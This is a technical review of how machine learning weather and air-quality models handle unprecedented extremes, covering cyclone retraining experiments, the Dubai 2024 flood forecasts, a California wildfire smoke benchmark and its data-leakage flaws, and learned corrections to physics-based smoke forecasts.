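The version trained without strong storms scored about as well as the others on the usual global measures, root mean square error and anomaly correlation. Anomaly correlation measures how well a forecast reproduces the pattern of departures from normal weather. Its scores were also similar for the tropics alone and for Category 1 and 2 cyclones.

Cyclones cover about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations, according to an estimate cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). If a model's squared error at those points rose from the global average to ten times that value, the global mean squared error would rise by 4.5% and the root mean square error by about 2.2%. Category 5 storms occupy far fewer points on far fewer days, so a complete failure on them would not be noticeable in a yearly average.

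The model also forecast the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well when its training data left out strong storms. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare, so every version of the model could learn them. Good track forecasts therefore don't show that a model can handle a storm of unprecedented strength.

### Learning from another ocean

Networks trained without strong storms from one ocean basin still forecast such storms there. This surprised the team, because the inputs implicitly identify the location, for instance through topography, so a network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean. The networks seem instead to have learned something about strong cyclones in general.

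The western Pacific test is better evidence than the North Atlantic test. The western Pacific accounts for about 51% of the cyclones deleted in the global version, and the test set contained 13 storms from that basin. The North Atlantic accounts for about 9%, so a network trained without strong Atlantic storms still had most of the world's strong cyclones to learn from, and the test set contained at most seven Atlantic storms. In the western Pacific, forecasts were mostly worse than those from a network trained on all the data, perhaps because fewer intense storms remained to learn from.

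Similar pressure values in the training data are not enough for this kind of transfer. Winter storms in the middle latitudes often have pressures below 988 hPa, and they stayed in the training data after the deletions, but they did not help. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds are close to the centre, whereas a winter storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. In the tropics, winds rise steeply as pressure falls below about 1,000 hPa, but in the middle latitudes very low pressure often comes with light winds.

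A common proposal is to build physical laws into the network so that it extrapolates more safely. Sun and colleagues checked one law that cyclones approximately obey above the layer of air nearest the surface, the gradient-wind balance:

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

Here *Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* the distance from the storm's centre, *V* the wind circling it, *g* gravity and *f* the effect of the Earth's rotation. The inward push of the pressure difference on the left equals the outward centrifugal and Coriolis forces on the right. ERA5's cyclones satisfy this equation. The network's forecasts did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. The version that forecast Category 5 storms fairly well violated the balance about as badly as the version that failed to forecast them, so enforcing the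 balance might not fix the poor forecasts.

The experiment covers one hazard and one model, which was already old when the study appeared. Sun and colleagues chose it because newer models cost far more to train. They expect the result to hold for other models that learn in the same way, but only retraining those models would test this directly. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a rainfall generator. The generator was trained without 96 of the most extreme storm samples, including Hurricane Harvey, but still produced many storms in the excluded range when given each withheld storm's initial rainfall and a setting for extreme storms. The excluded samples were extreme in their combination of duration and peak intensity, so the model may have needed to combine familiar values in a new way more than it needed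 to produce new values.

### Dubai, April 2024

In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) name the two ways a model might forecast a locally unprecedented event. In extrapolation, the model learns from weaker events in the same place and applies the pattern to stronger ones. In translocation, it learns from events of the same kind elsewhere that were at least as strong, and applies the pattern in the new place. The retrained FourCastNet translocated between oceans but failed to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5.

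The researchers' test case was the storm that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report 144 mm at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half of rain, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. The wettest station recorded 259.5 mm in 24 hours, reportedly a national record. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km box around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for that box in the training period.

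Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both forecast a peak above 50 mm and got its timing right to within 6 to 12 hours. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm. FuXi forecast only about 25 mm at five days. Sun and colleagues attribute most of that shortfall to smoothing rather than to a cap at the local maximum, because FuXi's one-day forecast reached 44 mm.

They then looked for the source of the skill. Neither the wind nor the humidity over Dubai was unprecedented by itself, but together they carried more moisture northward there than at any time in the training data. Although this made the event out-of-distribution for Dubai, the same data contain many storms of the same type between 20°N and 50°N with as much moisture transport and as much rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

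Two further analyses support translocation, though less firmly than the cyclone experiment. Sun and colleagues calculated how much a tiny change in the input at each point of the globe would alter the Dubai rain forecast six hours later. In GraphCast the influence reached almost everywhere, and in AIFS it covered a wide band of latitudes. They suggest that this reach helps a model learn from distant events, but acknowledge that it doesn't prove such learning. Such learning may not require wide reach, because GraphCast applies the same learned rules everywhere.

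In the other analysis, Sun and colleagues capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours and fine-tuned GraphCast on the altered 2008–2017 data. The model's distribution of rainfall changed substantially across the northern middle latitudes and much less in the tropics, where heavy rain has other causes. Examples of a storm type therefore affect forecasts for that type well beyond the places where they occurred. However, the model also learned a false relationship, because the cap reduced the rain in those storms but left their winds and humidity unchanged. Deleting the storms and training from scratch would avoid this problem, but the team judged that it would take too much computing for GraphCast and AIFS.

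Learning from elsewhere did not make the models good at forecasting the heaviest rain in general. The five wettest storms of this type in 2020–2023 had peaks of about 90 to 100 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included wetter storms. Some shortfall is inevitable when a test selects the largest outcomes. Sun and colleagues also attribute the shortfall to the scarcity of such storms and the smoothing of small-scale features.

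Dubai is a single event, chosen after it happened. It may have been more predictable than most, since ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast it quite accurately. Still, it shows that a machine learning model can predict a value nearly twice the highest local value in its training data.

### Newer ensembles on 178 cyclones

The removal experiment used a model that gives one forecast at a time. Chalumeau and colleagues compared three newer systems that produce ensembles, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN (the model behind Google's WeatherNext 2), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones of at least Category 1. For the 125 storms of 2021–2023, they ran versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5. For the 53 storms of 2025, they used archived forecasts from FGN and an operational version of GenCast. The developers had fine-tuned both models on ECMWF's operational analyses.

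To score the tracks, they turned each ensemble's storm positions into a probability map and recorded the density at the storm's true position. In 2025, FGN gave the true position a higher density than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. FGN's average lead was 0.93 in the natural logarithm, so it typically gave the true position about 2.5 times the density. The earlier models, trained only on ERA5, had a much smaller lead. GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble on 68% of storms, and FourCastNet 3 did so on 58%.

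The track scores leave out 31 of the 178 storms because, in at least one model, too few ensemble members produced a storm that the software could match to the real one. The evaluation also covers only cyclones known to have formed, so it can't measure false alarms.

In 2025 the learned models also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately than the physics-based ensemble, and their advantage was larger around cyclones than over the whole globe. They reproduced the link between wind and pressure well, with rank correlations of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the ECMWF analysis.

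FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the analysis. The two models' ensembles were also too narrow, so the actual wind too often fell outside the range of forecasts. Even after fine-tuning, their winds and pressures were closer to ERA5's weak storms than to the analysis. Chalumeau and colleagues take this as a sign that the original training data still influence the models, though they did not test the cause.

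The average maximum wind in the 2025 analysis, over all storms and lead times, was 19.5 metres per second (about 38 knots), which is the strength of a weak tropical storm. The average is this low because each 15-day forecast includes the storm's early and dying stages. The wind results therefore describe cyclones in general more than Category 5 peaks.

The evaluation shows that learned ensembles can now forecast where dangerous cyclones will go better than a leading physics-based ensemble, and that their forecasts of the fields around the storms are more accurate too. But it doesn't test extrapolation, because all three models were trained on decades of strong cyclones. A version of FGN trained without them might fail just as FourCastNet did. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several of the researchers behind the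 removal experiment, still lists unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models.

### Correcting the winds

Forecasts that underestimate a cyclone's winds are easier to correct when there are strong storms to learn from. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on model on observed storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict the error in AIFS's cyclone forecasts from the forecast itself. A coding agent, Claude Fable 5, built the add-on model in a few hours under one scientist's direction. On 70 storms from 2025, the correction cut the average wind error from 28.9 knots to 10.8. FNV3, a Google DeepMind model trained specifically for cyclones, had an error of 10.2 knots. In the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, the corrected forecasts were about as good as the US National Hurricane Center's official ones (an average error of 11.0 knots against 10.7).

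Rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, is still hard for both models and human forecasters to predict. The average error was 71.1 knots for the uncorrected AIFS, 20.9 for the corrected version, 23.8 for FNV3 and 20.1 for the human forecasters, and nearly all of it was underestimation. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, Allen and colleagues found that every system forecast too low a peak, while Michigan Public (2025) reported that DeepMind's model correctly predicted its Category 5 intensity a week before landfall. Both can be true, because Category 5 begins at 137 knots and Melissa's winds reached 185 mph (about 161 knots), so a forecast could reach Category 5 and still be too low.

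Even an exceptional season offers little data on the strongest storms. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-most on record for one season, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). But all the Category 5 data in Allen and colleagues' comparison with official forecasts came from two storms.

### Hazards whose severe cases happen elsewhere

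None of these studies tested dust, smoke or ash, so any implications for those hazards are inferences. The most useful is that, for a town whose record is too short or mild to include a severe dust storm, a model trained on many regions should do better than one trained on the town alone, provided the other regions have had storms at least as bad as the one being forecast. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, similarly notes that translocation may work when good analogues exist elsewhere.

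The analogues also have to share the same cause as the event being forecast. Winter storms with comparable pressure did not help FourCastNet forecast hurricanes, and smoke episodes with comparable PM2.5 would probably do little to help a model forecast dust. Learning from other regions may also work less well for dust than for cyclones, because warm oceans are much alike but soils differ in how readily they release dust. A model would therefore need inputs that describe the ground as well as the wind.

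For the largest volcanic eruptions, a model may have no examples to learn from, even from other regions, because the satellite record may not contain an eruption of that size. Sun and colleagues' cyclone result suggests that a learned forecaster would predict something closer to the eruptions it was trained on, with no sign that the forecast was wrong. They propose adding stronger events, simulated with physics-based models, to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) have begun simulating such storms by slightly altering the starting conditions of past hurricanes.

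## Wildfire smoke in California: pretrained models tested on fires they had not seen

Time-series foundation models are large neural networks that developers train on many unrelated series, such as shop sales, electricity demand and web traffic, often with artificial series mixed in. Users then supply the recent values of a new series and get a forecast with no further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. This would suit a town with a new air monitor and no record of smoke, provided that what the network learned from other data also holds for smoke.

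The California smoke benchmark, published in July 2026, tested foundation models on real fires. Small recurrent networks trained on smoke records beat all of them. At the most dangerous concentrations, the foundation models did little better than a forecast that repeats the last reading. A flaw in how the benchmark separates training data from test data makes the small networks' lead uncertain, but it does not affect the comparison with repeating the last reading.

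### Twelve years of smoke

The team matched California's fire records with hourly PM2.5 readings from 79 monitors between February 2013 and November 2025. The median reading was 9 micrograms per cubic metre and the highest was 1,249. Almost 94% were below 35.5, the level at which the US air quality index category "unhealthy for sensitive groups" begins. Only 1,832 of the 650,091 distinct readings, or 0.28%, were above the hazardous threshold of 225.5. The index uses that threshold for 24-hour averages, but the benchmark applies it to single hours.

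Each forecast predicts the next 6, 12 or 24 hours of PM2.5 at one monitor from the previous 48 hours of readings. The simplest method, persistence, repeats the last reading for the whole period. It is hard to beat a few hours ahead because PM2.5 usually changes slowly.

The team trained three small networks from scratch on the smoke data. An LSTM processes the 48 hours in order and keeps a running summary. A BiLSTM combines two LSTMs, one running forwards and one backwards. A Transformer compares all the hours with each other directly. All three predict the change from the last reading, so an output of zero is the same as the persistence forecast. The BiLSTM has roughly 140,000 parameters, judging by its stated dimensions.

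The four foundation models were Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos-2 (120 million parameters), Salesforce's Moirai-2 and Time-MoE. The team also fine-tuned Chronos-2 and Time-MoE on the smoke data.

### Keeping each fire on one side of the split

A fire can burn for months, so splitting the data by date can put the same fire in both the training and test sets. If a fire burns from July to October and a researcher trains on data from before 1 September and tests on the rest, the training and test data share the same fuel, valley and monitor. A good score may then show only that the model can predict the later stages of a fire it was trained on. Researchers call this leakage. A single cut-off date for the whole dataset causes leakage only for fires burning on that date, whereas cutting each fire's record in two would cause it for every fire. Splitting forecasts at random would be worse still,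 because the benchmark starts a new forecast every six hours and neighbouring forecasts share 42 of their 48 input hours.

To prevent this, the team made one continuous sequence for each fire-monitor pair and kept the 891 of 1,375 sequences that had at least 72 hours of data. They ranked the sequences by peak PM2.5, divided them into five severity groups, and randomly split each group across five subsets, or folds. After that, they cut the sequences into windows of 48 hours of input and 24 hours to forecast, so each of the 277,866 windows stayed in the same fold as its sequence. The team trained on four folds and tested on the fifth, repeating this until every fold had served as the test.

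The benchmark's name for this is "leave-one-incident-out", but each round leaves out between 176 and 180 sequences. Five-fold grouping is sound and takes much less computation, since it needs five training runs per model instead of 891. It also gives the networks slightly less training data than leaving out one incident at a time would.

Balancing the folds by severity makes the scores more stable, but every training set then contains smoke about as bad as nearly all the smoke in the test set. The benchmark therefore tests models on new fires of familiar severity. This is an easier test than the cyclone experiment, in which researchers removed every strong storm from the training data.

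### What the models scored

The table averages the results over five folds and three forecast lengths. Errors are in micrograms per cubic metre. For F1, a window counts as an event if PM2.5 passes the threshold in at least one forecast hour.

| | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error | F1 above 35.5 | F1 above 225.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 6.44 | 16.23 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| LSTM | 5.28 | 13.22 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
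| BiLSTM | 5.16 | 12.58 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Transformer | 5.76 | 13.70 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | 5.56 | 14.37 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 5.61 | 23.45 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Moirai-2, zero-shot | 5.60 | 14.42 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Time-MoE, zero-shot | 5.92 | 14.95 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 5.43 | 15.67 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Time-MoE, fine-tuned | 5.49 | 14.07 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

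The BiLSTM's mean error was 20% lower than that of persistence, and the zero-shot models' errors were 8 to 14% lower. Three of the four zero-shot models also had smaller mean errors than the Transformer trained on local smoke data.

At the hazardous threshold, TimesFM and Time-MoE scored slightly below persistence. Moirai-2 scored 0.04 above it, Chronos-2 0.05 and the BiLSTM 0.14. The windows came from a much smaller number of separate smoke episodes, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

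In hour-by-hour plots of one severe fire, which peaked near 956, all the models' six-hour forecasts followed the timing of the surges and came close to their height. At 24 hours, the models more often missed the sharpest peaks and got their timing wrong. Once the smoke was clearing, the trained, zero-shot and fine-tuned models were nearly indistinguishable.

### The same hours under two fires

The benchmark has 1,726,019 records but only 650,091 distinct readings, because the same monitor's readings can appear under more than one fire when several burn at once. Each reading appears 2.7 times on average.

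The experiment included the copies. The 891 sequences must contain at least 1,726,002 hours to produce 277,866 windows six hours apart, and that is all but 17 of the records. The average sequence is therefore about 81 days long, and much of it presumably covers periods of ordinary air quality.

Each sequence stays within one fold, but two sequences that cover the same hours at the same monitor can go into different folds, with about an 80% chance of this if they are assigned at random. At least 62% of the records are readings that appear more than once, so on average, at least half the hours in a test fold also appear in the training data under another fire's name. Most sequence lengths must also be multiples of six hours, which suggests that the sequences cover whole days. If so, many test windows would have exact duplicates in training, including both the input and the correct answer.

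The benchmark may have another leak between its training and test data. Its summary lists 1,375 fires, but its methods section lists 1,375 pairs of a fire and a monitor. Both can be right only if each fire has a single monitor. If some fires have several monitors, smoke from the same fire could be in the training data at one monitor and in the test data at another in the next town.

Only the small networks and the fine-tuned models can gain from this, because persistence and the zero-shot models do no training on the smoke data. Nobody has measured how large the gain is. The BiLSTM is probably too small to memorise most of its roughly 220,000 training windows, but it would be most likely to memorise the hazardous ones, which are few and produce the largest squared errors. Its lead of 0.09 over the best foundation model at the hazardous level is therefore the least secure number in the table.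 The copies also distort the scores of all the models, because hours when many fires were burning count several times.

A split by date would have kept the copies together, since both copies of an hour have the same date. Holding out whole fire seasons would be safer. It would also keep neighbouring monitors' records of the same plume from appearing in both the training and test data.

### Why Chronos-2 sometimes missed by so much

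Chronos-2's mean absolute error was ordinary (5.61), but its root mean square error (23.45) was far higher than any other model's. Its R², the share of the variation in PM2.5 that the forecasts explain, was −0.08, below the zero it would have scored by always forecasting the overall average. At 24 hours, R² fell to −0.98.

A few very large errors can cause this pattern. If one forecast hour in 2,900 were wrong by 1,000 micrograms, the mean absolute error would rise by only 0.34. The mean squared error would rise by about 345, enough to raise Moirai-2's root mean square error from 14.4 to 23.5. Chronos-2's error also varied more between folds, with a standard deviation of 15.3, against 2.1 to 2.5 for the other zero-shot models. Numbers like these would arise if its error were around 16 in four folds and above 50 in the fifth.

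The cause may be the way Chronos-2 scales its data, though nobody has tested this. According to the first version of the *Chronos-2* report, by Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), the model subtracts the mean μ of the recent history from each value *x*, divides by the standard deviation σ, and then applies a function that behaves like a logarithm for large values:

*z* = sinh⁻¹((*x* − μ)/σ)

This reduces the influence of outliers during training. Converting a forecast back to micrograms requires the reverse step, *x* = μ + σ sinh(*z*), which grows exponentially. Suppose two smoky days have a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 100. Network outputs of 2, 3 and 4 then become forecasts of 513, 1,152 and 2,879. Without the logarithm-like step, the same outputs would give 350, 450 and 550. A modest overshoot in the network's output can therefore become a huge one in micrograms when the air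 is already smoky and variable.

The short history may have made the problem worse. Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 past values (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026, longer version of *Chronos-2*), but the benchmark supplied 48, covering two days. A mean and standard deviation calculated from two days can change greatly when a plume arrives.

### What LoRA repaired

Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in a model, which is expensive and can erase useful knowledge. The team used a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If *W*₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

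*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix with *r* columns, *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns contains 589,824 numbers. With *r* = 8, *A* and *B* together contain 12,288, about 2% as many. The benchmark used *r* = 8 for Time-MoE. For each test fold, the team fitted new corrections on the other four folds.

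For Chronos-2, LoRA cut the root mean square error from 23.45 to 15.67 and raised R² from −0.08 to 0.60. The mean absolute error fell slightly, to 5.43. This removed most of the instability, but the root mean square error was still higher than that of every other model except persistence, and it still varied more between folds.

However, Chronos-2 was worse at warning after fine-tuning. Its F1 fell at all four thresholds in the benchmark's main results, including from 0.54 to 0.51 at the hazardous level. This may be because training that removes extreme overestimates also lowers some correct high forecasts. Time-MoE improved on every measure, but its F1 at the hazardous level rose only enough to match persistence.

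Chronos-2 was fine-tuned for only 500 steps of 256 windows each, or 128,000 windows, which is less than one pass through the training data. More training might help, although fine-tuning has had uneven results elsewhere. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) tested LoRA and full fine-tuning on business and hospital records and found that both generally improved the forecasts but sometimes made them worse.

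### A median seldom sounds the alarm

TimesFM, Chronos-2 and Moirai-2 produce a range of possible values, and the team used the median as the forecast. The median exceeds 225.5 only if the model puts the chance of exceeding that level above one half. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) points out that for a series that is usually zero, a median can't distinguish a 1% chance of an event from a 49% chance.

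The benchmark's definition of an event makes this worse, because a window of up to 24 hours counts as hazardous if any one hour is. If each hour has a 10% chance of passing the threshold, the median stays below it in every hour. But if the hours were independent, the chance that at least one of 24 passes would be 92%. Real hours are far from independent, so the true chance lies between 10% and 92%, and it may well justify a warning.

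The small networks were trained on squared error, so their forecasts lean towards the mean. In right-skewed data, the mean is higher than the median and so passes high thresholds more often. The comparison at the hazardous level therefore partly reflects whether a model forecasts the mean or the median. Mean absolute error rewards the median, which should favour the foundation models, but the BiLSTM and LSTM still beat them on it.

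Schoess and von Wangenheim tested two remedies on five datasets of rare events, including shop sales, taxi pickups and web page views. The task was to rank the next 64 hours or days by how likely an event was in each. Forecasts from 12 foundation models were barely better than simple summaries of the past, and often worse. Averaging the values in the forecast range instead of taking the median improved the ranking for most of the models that report a median. Schoess and von Wangenheim also froze six of the models and trained a simple classifier on each one's internal calculations to predict events. The classifier beat the model's own forecast in 29 of 30 comparisons. In three of the five datasets, the best of these classifiers also beat decision trees trained directly on the raw history.

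None of the five datasets involves air quality, and in all of them events are much more common than hazardous smoke in California. But the result suggests that pretrained models can contain information about rare events that their standard forecasts don't show. A small classifier trained on past exceedances would be easy to add to the smoke benchmark.

### Smoke that has not yet arrived

Every model in the benchmark uses only past PM2.5 readings from one monitor as input. If a fire starts 100 km upwind, readings in town may look normal until the plume arrives, so no method can predict that arrival from them alone. The scores therefore mostly measure how well models forecast whether smoke will continue, return or clear once it has arrived. Even persistence, which can forecast a hazardous hour only if the air is already hazardous, reaches an F1 of 0.49. Scoring the windows that begin in clean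 air separately would show whether any model can warn of a first arrival.

The team proposes adding wind, humidity, burned area and the heat of the fire as inputs, which Chronos-2 accepts. These may help a pretrained model less than hoped. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether foundation models use a second series that gives advance notice of the first. One test used two gauges 100 miles apart on the Delaware River, where changes upstream reach the downstream gauge about 14 hours later. An upwind air monitor would give similar advance notice of smoke. Adding the upstream gauge cut the error of DLinear, a simple model with 840 adjustable numbers, by 24%, but cut Chronos-2's error by only 6%. Chronos-2 had been more accurate without the extra gauge, so the two ended up about equal.

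### What general pretraining carried over

The benchmark paper attributes the foundation models' weakness partly to the absence of values above 500 micrograms in their pretraining data. This explanation is doubtful as stated, because Chronos-2 rescales each history by its own mean and standard deviation, so a series that varies around 500 and the same series divided by 100 are identical after scaling. A plume is unusual because it brings a jump many times larger than anything in the preceding two days, not because its values are high, and a general collection of series may contain few jumps with the same shape and timing.

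Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that forecasts from Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, another foundation model, drifted back towards the average of the history and underestimated exponential growth, which would be harmful in exactly these cases. They tested the models on very simple artificial series, such as straight lines, waves and exponential curves. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on exponential series alone cut its errors on them by more than half, so the model could learn the pattern. Fine-tuning it on all 28 kinds of series at once produced only small gains, and it improved on some kinds but got worse on others.

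This matches the cyclone evidence that examples from elsewhere help when they share the same cause. Pretraining on data from shops and power grids teaches a network about daily cycles, trends and the usual spread of errors, which is enough to improve on persistence in average error. It teaches little about how smoke builds up and returns, and the gain over persistence had nearly vanished by the hazardous level. The benchmark's leak does not affect this finding, because neither the pretrained models nor persistence trained on the smoke data. It is still unclear whether local training adds as much as the BiLSTM's score suggests.

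### Foundation models on ordinary air

Foundation models did better in two other tests on air quality. *Air Quality Arena* (Bharadwaj, Gupta and Arjunan, 2026) compared 11 of them with six conventional methods on more than 14,000 series from seven countries. The models had a week of hourly data and predicted the next day. Ten of the 11 foundation models scored better overall than the best conventional method, a Transformer called PatchTST, though some were only slightly better. For PM2.5 at 445 US monitors, the best foundation model had a mean absolute error of 2.92, compared with 2.96 for PatchTST and 3.01 for Chronos-2.

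Chronos-2 did not make extremely large errors on the US PM2.5 data. Its root mean square error was 5.68, within the range of the other models. It had a history three and a half times as long as in California, and air quality was mostly ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their conventional models on the first year and tested all models on the following two, so the same hour could not appear in both the training and test data. But one year may contain few severe smoke episodes, whereas the California networks had examples from twelve years. The foundation models' errors were largest in India and Mexico. In India, where monitors recorded an average PM2.5 of 57 micrograms, PatchTST did no better than repeating the previous day's values.

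Rollo, Angelinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond traditional models*, tested TimesFM and IBM's Granite on data from low-cost PM2.5 sensors in ten cities. Both beat networks trained on each sensor's own data, most clearly at short lead times, and fine-tuning Granite helped little. The local networks had only about 4,000 hours of data per sensor on average, less than six months, which is when pretraining should help most.

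But the result has no bearing on smoke, because the team removed outliers before training and testing. They used the interquartile range rule, which in its usual form deletes any reading above the upper quartile by more than one and a half times the spread of the middle half of the readings. At a sensor where the middle half lies between 5 and 15 micrograms, the rule would delete everything above 30. Rollo and colleagues then filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between the remaining readings and left the filled hours out of the scores. In Delhi, the filled hours made up 41% of the data. The same process would have removed a week of heavy wildfire smoke from both the training data and the test.

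## Wildfire smoke: predicting fire emissions and correcting physics-based forecasts

Unlike the models in the California benchmark, a physics-based smoke forecast can predict smoke that has yet to arrive, because it starts from the fire. Its weak point is the source term, the estimate of how much smoke the fire emits. Nobody measures this directly for large fires, and a forecast for tomorrow needs tomorrow's emissions. Researchers have used machine learning both to predict the fires that produce these emissions and to correct the finished forecast.

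### From satellite detection to ground-level smoke

Most operational smoke forecasts in the United States follow roughly the same steps, which Hung, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Fire Intensity and spRead forecAst (FIRA)*, describe:

1. Satellites detect fires and measure their fire radiative power, the rate at which a fire gives off heat as radiation, in megawatts (MW).
2. The system converts this heat into an amount of smoke, using emission factors for the type of fuel.
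3. It also uses the heat to estimate how high the plume rises, since a hotter fire lifts its smoke further.
4. A weather model carries the smoke on the wind, mixes it through the air and removes some of it by rain and settling.

To forecast smoke, most systems reuse the latest satellite measurements of a fire and assume that the fire stays where it is. This is the persistence forecast applied to the fire instead of the air. It underestimates smoke while a fire is growing and overestimates it once the fire is dying down.

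Extreme fires can also disrupt the first step, because thick smoke and cloud hide the flames from the satellite. In June 2023, smoke from fires in Quebec raised New York's daily mean PM2.5 to 148 micrograms per cubic metre. According to *Global data-driven prediction of fire activity* (Di Giuseppe, McNorton and colleagues, 2025), NASA's MODIS instruments missed much of the burning, so smoke emission estimates based on satellite observations were far too low.

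A model that underestimates a fire's heat also underestimates its smoke emissions and releases the smoke too low. Near the fire, these errors partly cancel at ground level, because the smoke is thinner but closer to the ground. Far downwind they add up, because less smoke reaches the faster winds higher up.

### Errors in both directions

Physics-based models can overestimate smoke as well as underestimate it, which makes them harder to correct. *Evaluating Chemical Transport and Machine Learning Models for Wildfire Smoke PM2.5* (2024) compares three estimates of daily smoke PM2.5 across the contiguous United States in 2020, a very active fire year. Two came from GEOS-Chem and the Community Multiscale Air Quality model, which are chemical transport models that compute how pollutants move and react. The third came from machine learning. During extreme smoke in the western states, the transport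 models' estimates were up to three to five times too high compared with measurements from official monitors and low-cost PurpleAir sensors. The machine learning estimate largely agreed with the measurements. In the East, where there was much less smoke that year, the transport models did modestly better.

This was an estimate of what people breathed on past days, not a forecast, so it could use data from those days that a forecaster wouldn't have. Learned estimates of this kind are also usually fitted to monitor readings, which makes it easier for them to match monitors. The learned model's advantage in heavy smoke is therefore weak evidence of how well it would forecast.

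Calibrating and combining the three approaches gave the best estimates. Individually, they led to similar estimates of the deaths linked to light smoke but very different ones for heavy smoke.

### Correcting HRRR-Smoke in Alaska

HRRR-Smoke, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), forecasts smoke hour by hour on a 3 km grid. Mao, Bellamy and Wang (2026) report in *Air Quality Nowcasting and Forecasting in Alaska Using Low-Cost Sensors and Satellites* that its forecasts of ground-level PM2.5 in Alaska during wildfires have been too low by up to a factor of five. They trace part of the error to a feedback missing from the model. Smoke absorbs sunlight, which warms the air aloft and cools the ground. This strengthens the temperature inversion, a layer of warm air over cold air that traps smoke near the surface. On a smoky day in Fairbanks, measurements showed a strong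 inversion, but the model simulated none.

*Using Machine Learning to Reconstruct Historical Surface PM2.5 in Summer Alaska* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the learned correction. A small convolutional network takes eleven HRRR-Smoke outputs for one place. Two describe smoke, near the ground and summed over the whole air column. The others describe weather, including wind, temperature, humidity, rain and the depth of the air layer in which smoke mixes. The network learns to predict the daily PM2.5 measured by a PurpleAir sensor at the same place, after a standard adjustment for humidity. Alaska had about 120 of these sensors in 2022. The team trained and tested the network on the summers of 2021 and 2022, then checked it on parts of the 2019 and 2023 seasons.

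The two smoke variables were the most useful inputs. When the sensor read high but HRRR-Smoke had little smoke at ground level, it usually had plenty overhead, and the network learned to move some of it down. In a separate talk, Mao concluded that the bias probably comes more from the height of the smoke than from the strength of the emissions.

Mao and colleagues report that the correction reduced the bias to 20%. They made this comparison for July 2022, which falls within the period used to train and test the 2024 version, so it may overstate the network's accuracy. The 2019 and 2023 periods are a better test, and in those periods the network improved on HRRR-Smoke, though it still sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated.

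The network cannot make up for a fire that the satellites missed, because if HRRR-Smoke has no smoke anywhere in the column, the network has none to move down. Dong and colleagues address this with aerosol optical depth, a satellite measure of how strongly particles in the whole air column dim sunlight. Where the satellite measure is clearly inconsistent with the network's value, they replace that value with one derived from the satellite. This works for maps of past days but not for forecasts, because there are no satellite observations of future days.

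### Forecasting where fires will burn

ECMWF has run a machine-learning model of fire activity since 2023. It forecasts the probability that MODIS will detect a fire in each 9 km grid cell on each day. Di Giuseppe and colleagues trained it on worldwide detections, using data on weather, fuel (how much vegetation there is and how moist it is) and ignition (lightning, population, roads and similar factors). The model is a sequence of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Adding up the probabilities over a region gives the expected number of fires, so 1,000 cells at 2% each would give 20.

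Canada's 2023 season was more widespread than any in the training data, but Di Giuseppe and colleagues found that the model gave good forecasts of both the location and the total amount of fire activity up to ten days ahead. This included Quebec, where two lightning outbreaks in June started hundreds of fires. They support this mainly with maps and daily charts, and don't report a separate score for the event. If the result holds, a likely reason is that the model was trained on global data. The season was unprecedented for Canada, but it may have combined dryness, fuel and lightning in ways the model had learned from other regions. AI weather models seem to have drawn on other regions in the same way when forecasting the Dubai storm.

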